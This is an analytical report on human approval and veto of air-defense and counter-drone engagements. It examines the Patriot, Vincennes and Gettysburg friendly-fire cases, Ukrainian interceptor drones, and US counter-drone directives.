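Before the second shootdown, a Patriot battalion could launch without approval from higher command. Afterwards the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, required them to get specific authorization from an Air Force controller before firing, even in self-defense.

This put the decision with people who had a wider view of friendly flights, but reaching them took time. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for such a request to be practical, so the change in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot fired no more missiles in that phase of the war, and by luck Iraq sent no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

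Whether the restriction was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake would have been. Patriot had engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. On those numbers, letting the system fire unchecked was worse than never firing at all only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as not firing at a real missile. Two shootdowns are too few to give a reliable error rate. Each jet carried one or two people, while the first missile that Patriot stopped over Kuwait threatened an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, according to the Army commanders whom Riggs cites.

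The same numbers support checking each shot more than they support giving up Patriot. With an independent check that was right 70% of the time, operators would on average have stopped about two shots at real missiles for each friendly aircraft they spared. In the earlier example, where only 2% of the system's targets were friendly, the same check stopped 21 shots at real missiles for each friendly aircraft spared. But the check would have needed evidence from a source other than the radars that produced the errors.

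The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over Patriot. It also called for better links between air defense units and repairs to Mode 4 IFF, which was already well known for performing poorly in exercises. Hawley supports more human oversight but thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a complex automated system reliably, partly because they have trouble staying alert and keeping track of the wider situation. Even with a redesigned console, Hawley would still expect operators to miss some of the system's mistakes.

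The Army adopted some of these changes. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists better software for classifying aircraft and missiles, and satellite radios linking battalion command centers with the headquarters that authorizes engagements. A faster link shortens the wait for permission, but whoever grants it still needs time to decide. Similar limits on Patriot's authority to fire were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

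In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). In The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asks listeners to imagine being the tactical director there, a first lieutenant of 25 or 26 sitting beside the soldier responsible for warning of an attack.

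## When people decided to fire and were wrong

If the Patriot system had needed a person's approval for each missile in April 2003, an order to ready the launchers would not have led to a Navy pilot's death. But requiring approval protects an aircraft only if the person deciding knows roughly what the aircraft is. The captains of the US cruisers Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024 each decided to fire on an aircraft they had misidentified.

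### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of July 3, 1988, USS Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military shared with airlines. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Three minutes after takeoff, one of the ship's two guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center. Two of the ship's missiles then hit the airliner, killing everyone aboard, roughly 290 people.

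The Navy's account is *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty was on the staff of US Central Command, which ran American operations in the Gulf, so he was not an outsider. But he had the tapes on which Aegis recorded its radar data and many of the crew's button presses, and the tapes contradict what the crew said on several points. The tapes don't cover the displays used by the captain and his air defense adviser, so nobody knows exactly what those two called up on their screens.

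Impact came 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the aircraft was first detected, 47 nautical miles (87 kilometers) away. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, put the real decision window at less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten nautical miles. Rogers still had more time than the 9 to 15 seconds that captains reported having in the Red Sea.

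### How an Airbus became an F-14

A sailor had labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast. About three minutes into the flight, the sailor in charge of identification got an IFF reply in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use. The Navy associated the reply's code, 1100, with Iran's F-14 fighters, some of which had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. That sailor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

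The reply almost certainly came from a different aircraft. The sailor's IFF unit picked up replies from one small area at a time, which was set when the sailor selected a track and didn't move with it. The sailor left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds, so the unit was still set to Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown away. Layers of air above the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Aegis also sent its own queries, and the only reply it recorded from the airliner was 6760, the Mode 3 code the control tower had assigned.

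The crew's second mistake was to think Flight 655 was descending. An aircraft diving toward a ship may be attacking it, but the tapes show Flight 655 climbing steadily, as airliners do after takeoff, until the missiles hit.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What members of the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 in a radio warning, though one sailor remembered a descent |
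| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 according to one sailor, 7,700 according to another |
| 12 | 12,370 | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 |
| 10 (launch) | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

Most reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept breaking into the voice circuit because the officers seemed too absorbed in the gunboats. Near the end, the coordinator was shouting. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have confused the range and altitude readings, or passed on only the shrinking range, which others took for altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

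Some of the wrong numbers may have entered the crew's memories only after the launch. One sailor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet and six nautical miles away. It was at that height 33 seconds after impact, as it fell. Others remembered a speed of about 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at 380. In the last minutes an operator had briefly called up track number 4474, which had earlier belonged to the airliner, and got data for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The similar speeds may be a coincidence. Fogarty checked whether the data link between ships had mixed up the airliner's track with another and found that it had not.

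### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

People had supplied both of the aircraft's labels, "assumed enemy" and "F-14". They did not overrule a correct identification by Aegis, because Aegis had not identified the aircraft at all. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's radar operators couldn't tell how large the aircraft was.

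Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed, climb and Mode 3 code. These readings were consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode 3 codes and followed commercial air routes. Fogarty therefore concluded only that a captain relying on the Aegis data alone "might not have engaged".

For the most part, the key officers didn't look at the computer's data, so they didn't exactly reject it, although the case is often used as an example of people doing so. Rogers had the large screen set to show the gunboats, and it couldn't display altitude anyway. He relied on spoken reports about aircraft. The air defense adviser had a smaller display that could show altitude, but didn't check it before passing on reports that the aircraft was diving. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown it climbing. The adviser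 told investigators that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues who had proved reliable before.

Reading one track takes about five seconds, by the estimate used earlier for a raid of forty. The adviser had well over a minute, which was ample time for this check even during a gun battle.

### A captain who waited

Rogers had told his superiors that he meant to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and the adviser recommended firing at that range. Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. The airliner took about a minute and a half to fly the next ten nautical miles.

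Rogers's information got worse during that delay, which shows that waiting for better evidence can lead a captain to act on a new mistake. The altitude reports reaching him were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Reports that it was diving began soon afterward, and Crowe estimated that Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of them.

The deadline also depended on what the crew believed. Iran had Maverick missiles, with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and Rogers thought F-14s could carry them. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two nautical miles. At the airliner's speed, waiting to fire until it was two nautical miles away instead of ten would have added about 75 seconds. Rogers couldn't have used all of that time, because his own missiles needed some distance to intercept a target.

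Several safeguards also failed to give him independent evidence:

- **The timetable.** The crew had the commercial flight schedule, and the identification sailor consulted it when the track appeared. But Flight 655 was taking off 27 minutes late.
- **Radio warnings.** The ship sent some of its warnings on a military distress frequency. It sent others on the international one, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to be listening. The wording also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Rogers counted the silence as a sign of hostility.
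- **A second approval.** Rogers asked the commander of the task force, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for agreement. Less told him to warn the aircraft first and otherwise concurred, but had no live data from the ship and was relying on the same report of an F-14.

Others judged the aircraft more accurately. An officer on the Vincennes saw the track slowly rising, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the report. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 nautical miles away, two sailors thought it was a regular flight carrying pilgrims. They remembered telling the officer directing the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one. The released timeline, which has many deletions, contains no message passing that judgment to Rogers.

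Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false report of a dive mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and gave the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft nine nautical miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He thought Rogers was entitled to suspect an attack until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". The defense secretary followed Crowe's advice and had the censure withdrawn.

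If Crowe was right, a correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner, because the crew had assumed from the start that it was hostile and needed proof otherwise to stop. The important choice would then have been a sailor's first label for the aircraft, long before anyone turned a firing key. Still, Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and Rogers listed the descent among his reasons for firing.

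The errors about the airliner's flight persisted after it was shot down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. It had actually been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

### Gettysburg and the jets coming home

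In December 2024, USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the other ships in its strike group. The Navy released its investigation of that month's friendly-fire incident on December 4, 2025. Many of the report's 152 pages are heavily redacted, so outsiders still can't follow every step of the decision to fire.

The ships had little recent practice working together. The strike group had planned ten days of training together at sea but managed only two, because the East Coast was short of the tankers that refuel ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on December 18, three days before the Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen.

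Meanwhile, the equipment that should have shown the crew where friendly aircraft were kept failing. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept dropping out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults in the IFF system. The display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or failed to match replies to the right tracks. People on the ship knew about these faults but didn't report them properly up the chain of command.

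Gettysburg's officers also took no part in planning the December 21 strikes. Sailors in the combat information center didn't understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to object, Marine Corps Times reported.

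The strike group faced a real threat. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites an official who told The War Zone that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident.

Then the jets came back while a new watch was taking over in the combat information center. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage. The IFF system was malfunctioning again, and a radar plane overhead also had a fault. People on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so when two more F/A-18s approached, labeled "unknown", the team took them for cruise missiles.

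### What silence means when the IFF is broken

The sailors now on watch didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working. That gap in their knowledge could change the right decision completely. Suppose an unknown track is as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that missiles never answer an IFF query. If r is the share of friendly jets whose replies reach the screen, the chance that a silent track is friendly is

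(1 − r) / (2 − r)

With working equipment and an r of 98%, that chance is about 2%. If the equipment is broken, r is zero and the chance stays at 50%, because silence is then no evidence either way. If the equipment works half the time, the chance is about 34%.

With the 9% threshold from the earlier example, where shooting a friend is ten times as bad as stopping a shot at a threat, the captain should fire on the silent track if the IFF works and hold fire if it works only half the time or not at all. These numbers are invented, but the screen would look the same in all three cases, so only someone who knew about the fault could tell which one applied.

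### Two missiles, then five minutes

At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the group had been treating as an enemy cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. Marine Corps Times reported that the strike group's battle watch captain, who ran the watch for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The War Zone reported that people on Gettysburg ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

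The first jet's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned toward them. The second jet's crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming their way. The pilot lit the afterburners and asked the other crew member to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

There are conflicting accounts of that near miss. AP (2025) reported that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, which would be a successful veto of a missile in flight. The aircrew said its motor burned out before it passed them, but that doesn't show whether the ship disabled it, because missiles of this type normally coast for the last part of a long flight. If someone on Gettysburg did disable it, they did so after the jet's crew had started to flee.

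The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but never fired on it. The published accounts don't explain what spared it.

An order in the first half minute might have prevented the second launch. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators held that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in to stop it. They also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Human reaction speed alone therefore does not explain the failure, as it would for an operator facing a hypersonic missile.

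### Why the captain was wrong

The investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain awareness. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it by the "totality of information" available to the crew, not just by what Hodges believed when he fired, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also counted the faulty equipment and weak training against him, because he could have understood both problems and acted on them.

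This is a stricter standard than the one Crowe applied to Rogers, whose decision he judged by "what was in his mind at the time". A captain who sincerely believed that cruise missiles were approaching would have a good defense under Crowe's standard. Rogers might have failed the newer one, since consoles a few feet away showed the airliner climbing. A captain can meet the newer standard only by finding out before an attack which instruments are unreliable, and by having a crew that will speak up.

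The Navy uses the term "forceful backup" for challenging a superior who seems to be making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser as a cause, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion across the group. On the Vincennes, an officer did speak up about a commercial aircraft, but only once and against several louder voices.

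Investigators also blamed crew members at several levels for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Marine Corps Times quotes them as describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is close to automation bias, but the crew could doubt the display only if it knew about the faults, and the new watch apparently did not know about them.

Officers on the Vincennes would have done better to trust the console over their colleagues, and those on the Gettysburg to trust their console less. Telling all crews to be more skeptical of machines, or less, therefore wouldn't have helped both ships.

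It would also be unfair to blame only Hodges, whom the Navy relieved of command in January 2025. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

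### Ten seconds near Tehran

On January 8, 2020, an air defense crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it was expecting retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach commanders for approval, and had ten seconds to decide.

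Iranian investigators later reported that the crew had moved its launcher without realigning it, so the screen showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction. They also said the rules barred an operator who couldn't reach the command center from firing, but the operator was still able to fire. The ten-second figure comes from the force that fired. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, has rejected Iran's account as incomplete.

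Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and an F-16 was lost in the area of the Strait of Hormuz on December 4 of that year. Reports so far suggest that other aircraft shot them down, rather than ships or ground batteries. Until investigators publish more, neither incident is good evidence about how people at air defense consoles decide whether to fire.

### How early the mistakes began

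For weeks, the Vincennes crew had been learning to expect an attack. The Navy sent the ship to the Gulf at five days' notice, so it missed two exercises that normally prepare crews for the region. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial flights. Yet Oman's control center handled at least 1,775 airliners in a single week. Crews mostly challenged the contacts that worried them, so the challenges taught them little about how common airliners were.

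They also remembered April 18, when Iranian jets had flown during a battle between ships, and the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark the year before. Intelligence officers had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. An aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas during a gunfight matched what they had reason to expect. When Rogers had one minute left to decide, they had already been treating the aircraft as an F-14 for about three minutes.

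More time to decide at the end would not necessarily have helped. Rogers gained a minute and a half by waiting and received worse information, while the Gettysburg's strike group let almost five minutes pass after the first sign of a mistake. The easiest corrections were available earlier. Someone could have moved the IFF unit's listening area along with the airliner. On Gettysburg, the outgoing watch could have briefly warned the incoming one that the IFF was unreliable.

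## Drone raids, where numbers are the problem more than speed

Most attack drones are slow, so a crew often has more time to deal with one than with a missile. But they are small, radars tend to detect them late, and dozens may arrive in one night.

Russia's standard long-range attack drone, the Geran-2, is a licensed copy of Iran's Shahed-136, and Ukrainians use both names for it. sUAS News' *British-Ukrainian interceptor ‘Griffen’ successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (2026) puts the speed of these propeller-driven models at 180 to 200 kilometers per hour, less than a fifth that of the subsonic missile in the earlier examples. They can still defeat an expensive defense. Jack Watling's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, describes how 75 Gerans, one after another, overwhelmed the first Patriot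 system that Ukraine lost. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack damaged the Patriot. If a defense has a 97% chance of stopping each drone, it has only about a 10% chance of stopping all 75.

### What one operator can do by hand

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, a 2025 article by Grigoraș and Mușat in a Romanian military journal, divides counter-drone defense into detecting, identifying, deciding and defeating, much the same steps as in other air defenses. In a manual system, the operator has to check each track, choose a gun, jammer or other weapon for it, activate the weapon and see whether it worked. Grigoraș and Mușat report that even the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense command system relied on people to work through these steps by hand.

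Suppose a radar detects a group of drones 5 kilometers from a base. At 200 kilometers per hour, they arrive in 90 seconds. If the operator takes 10 seconds to identify a drone, 5 to choose a weapon, and 15 to activate it and see whether it worked, the operator has time for three drones. The next table compares this with two ways of handing over some of the work. The last column is for jet-powered drones, which fly at 500 to 600 kilometers per hour.

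| How the operator and the system divide the work | Operator's time per drone | Drones handled at 200 km/h | Drones handled at 550 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does everything | 30 s | 3 | 1 |
| The operator identifies, and the system chooses a weapon and fires | 10 s | 9 | 3 |
| The system does everything unless the operator vetoes | 5 s | 18 | 6 |

In every row, twenty drones arriving together are too many for one operator. In the first two rows, the drones the operator doesn't reach get through to the base, while in the last row the system fires at them without anyone checking them.

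Birds and friendly drones take up the operator's time too. If half the tracks on the screen are harmless, an operator who can identify nine tracks will on average reach only four or five attackers.

Grigoraș and Mușat want people, helped by AI, to keep the authority to identify tracks, and the system to take over once a person has confirmed that a track is hostile. This arrangement, the second row of the table, triples the number of drones that one operator can handle and keeps the person at the step where outside knowledge helps most. But they go too far when they call the automated part "completely free of human error". If the operator wrongly confirms a friendly drone as hostile, the system will act on that mistake faster than a person would.

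### What Ukraine has automated

Ukraine first dealt with the large number of drones by spreading the work over many people. The Gerans flew below the radar horizon of most defense sites, so the Ukrainians set up a dense network of cheap acoustic sensors and combined their data with reports from mobile spotting teams on a shared digital map. Crews with heavy machine guns and searchlights drove to where the drones were heading. According to RUSI, this worked at first but took some 50,000 personnel.

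The map gives every unit the same picture, but a person still has to decide which drone to target. Software that continuously ranks the threats and recommends a weapon for each was still mostly a hope when Grigoraș and Mușat wrote. They describe most decision aids of the time as flat maps, sometimes with a sound to announce a new track.

Aiming a gun is easier to automate. A photograph in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) shows American airmen in Wyoming in May 2026 practicing with the SMASH 2000L, a computerized rifle sight, on balloons hanging from a drone. With sights of this type, the soldier still chooses the target, marks it and squeezes the trigger, and the computer delays the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit.

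Russia responded to the machine guns by flying its drones as high as 13,000 feet, out of their range, and Ukraine turned to interceptor drones that climb to hit them. British and Ukrainian engineers developed one of these, Octopus, which uses a camera in its nose and image recognition to steer itself in the last part of its flight. Factories in Ukraine began mass-producing it in November 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Serial production of Ukrainian drones-interceptors of Shahed UAVs Octopus launched* (2025), and Britain planned to build thousands more each month from early 2026, according to Rozouvan's *UK to provide Ukraine with thousands of Octopus interceptor UAVs each month*. Interceptors of all kinds destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

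In June 2026 Ukraine announced that a more automated interceptor had passed a combat test near Kharkiv. Its maker is MaXon Systems, according to SOFX's *Ukraine Develops AI-Powered Interceptor Drone That Autonomously Downs Shaheds* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* says that an operator watches the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described this as "one click" in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. The drone then flies to the target, recognizes it and hits it. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Ukraine's interceptor identifies and strikes Shaheds with no human control*, is therefore misleading.

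The ministry says the system automates 95% of the interception, from the launch of the interceptor drone to the destruction of the target. The operator chooses the target before the launch, so the 95% doesn't cover the decision to attack. In this report's terms, the operator is in the loop, because nothing launches without the operator's click.

But that click approves a symbol on a map, and the interceptor later has to find the matching object with its own camera. If a friendly drone is flying near the target, the interceptor could in principle lock onto that drone instead, even if the operator chose correctly.

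The crew does more with Zirka, another Ukrainian interceptor. Zoria (2026) reports in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* that Zirka's software detects, tracks and homes in on the target, while the crew mostly manages the speed at which the two drones close. That takes some flying skill but does little to help decide whether the target is the right one.

Makers promise more than these systems have shown. A 2026 press release in sUAS News, *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor*, advertises an interceptor that flies at 450 kilometers per hour and automatically turns around for another attack if it misses. The Griffen interceptor is meant to catch jet-powered drones, but its first announced success was against a slower Geran-2.

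### When the drones get faster

Jet-powered Gerans make speed a problem again. A third of them evaded interception in October 2026, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). By contrast, Euromaidan Press reported in June that Ukraine was stopping 95% of Russia's Shaheds. An interceptor that flies at 450 kilometers per hour can't chase down a jet flying at 550, so its crew has to launch it early, from ahead of the target.

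The fire crews on the ground have lost even more time. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Reaction time can fall about tenfold when drone speed only triples because some of the crew's work takes the same time at any speed. For example, if a crew detects a drone 4.4 kilometers away and needs 23 seconds to get its gun on target, it has about 60 seconds left if the drone flies at 190 kilometers per hour, and about 6 if it flies at 550.

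### Does Octopus need approval for each intercept?

*Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article about Ukraine's use of AI, describes the Octopus interceptor drone as designed to destroy drones without a person approving each intercept. It gives no source for this. RUSI mentions only that Octopus guides itself in the last stretch. Ukraine's General Staff says Octopus has an "automatic target-tracking module", as translated in Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions*. UNN's *Ukraine scales production of Octopus-100 interceptor drones* translates this as a homing module. Neither translation mentions launching at a target that nobody has chosen.

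The accounts would be consistent if a person chose the target and launched Octopus but didn't have to confirm the attack before impact. A person would still approve each intercept, only earlier. The Cipher Brief's article itself says that most systems still have an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy for jobs such as final guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that human oversight remained critical to decisions to engage. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Octopus steers itself at the end, but not that it chooses its own targets. It doesn't rule out that some units let Octopus choose them.

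The article also argues that requiring approval for every intercept in a large raid could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire "within fractions of a second". This is a good argument for a gun defending against a missile, but an interceptor drone that has to climb thousands of feet gains little from saving a fraction of a second. Its operator's difficulty is having forty targets to approve.

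A veto after launch may be harder to keep. Octopus steers itself partly so that it can work under radio jamming, and operators can't call back a drone that no longer receives their signals. The published accounts don't mention a way to call it off once it has found a target.

### A veto over a target, a raid or a night

When there are too many drones to check one by one, a commander can add operators or give each operator fewer and larger decisions. An operator's veto can cover a single target, a whole raid, or everything the system does in one area for a set period.

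A veto over each target lets the operator judge whether the system has identified the track correctly and whether the wreckage would land on a street or in a field. MaXon's system goes further and requires an operator's approval for each target. Drones come in raids, so a single crew may suddenly face more targets than it can check, even though the average workload is small when many crews share it. Interceptors destroyed 3,500 drones in May, or about 113 a day across the whole country. If those drones had been spread evenly and every launch had succeeded, one person spending 30 seconds on each could have approved them all in under an hour a day.

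Ukraine also has room to spread the work among crews. Gerans fly over hundreds of kilometers of its territory, and RUSI describes how crews along the route thin out each raid. Watling doubts that NATO would have as much depth in the Baltic states. Fewer crews there would face the same number of drones with less time, so approving each target might be impractical even with the same equipment.

If the veto covers a whole raid, the operator decides whether to let the system engage, say, 40 tracks from one direction as a group. Their number, origin and timing may make the attack obvious, and the operator may know whether any friendly aircraft should be nearby. But nobody has looked closely at track 23. If it turns out to be a friend, stopping the whole engagement to protect it also lets the 39 attackers through. Under the rule given earlier, stopping is right only if shooting the friend would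 be more than 39 times as bad as letting one attacker through. A control that removes a single track from the group avoids this trade-off, as long as the operator has noticed which track to remove.

A veto over an area and a period involves the fewest decisions and allows the most time for each. An officer might let the system fire at anything small, slow and below a certain height between two villages from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., and close the area if something changes. Before 2 a.m., the officer can call air traffic control, check when friendly drones are due back and find out what is on the ground below. After that, the officer judges whether the situation still matches the one they planned for, rather than judging individual targets. On the cruiser Gettysburg, a decision of this kind might have saved the jet. Someone who knew that the aircraft were returning could have barred the system from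 firing along their route without identifying either aircraft on the screen.

### When nobody is aboard the target

The case for letting a system fire at drones with less supervision is that its mistakes do less harm. An attack drone has no crew, and many interceptors are small compared with a Patriot missile. In the earlier example, shooting a friend was ten times as bad as stopping a shot at a threat, so the operator had reason to veto at a 9% chance that the track was friendly. If the friend is instead an unmanned drone whose loss is only a tenth as bad as letting an attacker through, the operator should veto only when the chance that it is friendly is above 91%. Almost no hurried check could make the operator that certain, so the operator might as well let the system fire.

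That changes if the object might be carrying people. If shooting down a small crewed plane is 100 times as bad as letting one attacker through, a 1% chance that the track is such a plane is enough to justify a veto. The argument for less supervision therefore depends on keeping crewed aircraft out of the area or reliably telling them apart from drones.

Intercepting a drone also endangers the people below. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) reports that, after a Russian attack in June 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesperson attributed some of the destruction to debris from targets the defenders had hit. A downed drone that falls on an apartment block may do as much harm as one that reaches its target. An operator with a minute to spare might wait until the drone has passed the houses before firing, provided a second crew can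 still stop it if the first misses.

Friendly drones also make defense harder, especially far from any front. Americans had lawfully registered more than a million drones by December 2024, and thousands of them fly on any given day, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Under those conditions, most of the drones an operator sees are harmless.

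Defenders sometimes fire at objects that aren't drones. On February 9, 2026, US border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at what they took for drug cartel drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that the objects were metallic party balloons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport. Even when the target is small and harmless, a laser beam that misses or passes it can endanger aircraft beyond it, and jamming can disrupt their navigation.

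### Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day two US officials, citing a preliminary report, said that the enemy drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning to the base, and that the defenders may have let the enemy drone pass by mistake (*Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan*, Associated Press, published by PBS NewsHour, 2024).

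The Army's full investigation, more than 4,500 pages long, describes lapses at the base. The Washington Post obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's account. The mother of Kennedy Sanders, one of the three dead, said that soldiers there had time to tell people to take cover but failed to because of "poor judgment". The story about the returning drone is best treated as an early explanation, not as the Army's conclusion.

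If the defenders mistook the drone for one of their own, a veto could not have helped, because there was no shot to stop. Someone would have had to notice that a track marked as friendly, or not marked at all, was in the wrong place.

Sounding an alarm takes much less certainty than firing. If failing to warn people is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. An operator who isn't sure whose drone is coming can therefore hold fire and still send everyone to the bunkers.

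Alarms also have drawbacks. At Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, they repeatedly sent American soldiers to their bunkers during the first night of the war with Iran. On the morning of March 1, 2026, the soldiers got the all clear after two and a half hours under cover. As they were coming out, they heard an unusual sound for about ten seconds before a drone hit a command center, killing six of them. WOND Radio's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that the Army found neither radar nor any other defense had detected the drone. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) also reports that it evaded the base's defenses. Nobody at Port Shuaiba could have approved or vetoed a shot, because the system had no track of the drone.

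### What the new American directives change

In the fall of 2026, the US government issued several documents on countering drones, mostly about getting equipment to bases faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the first on September 28, and the Pentagon released it on October 2. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the directive aims to speed up safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, and to approve tested systems for connection to military networks in days or weeks instead of months. Officials must treat delays in handling these requests as operational risks.

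Under a corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, officials are to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrections only change which lawyers handle the reviews.

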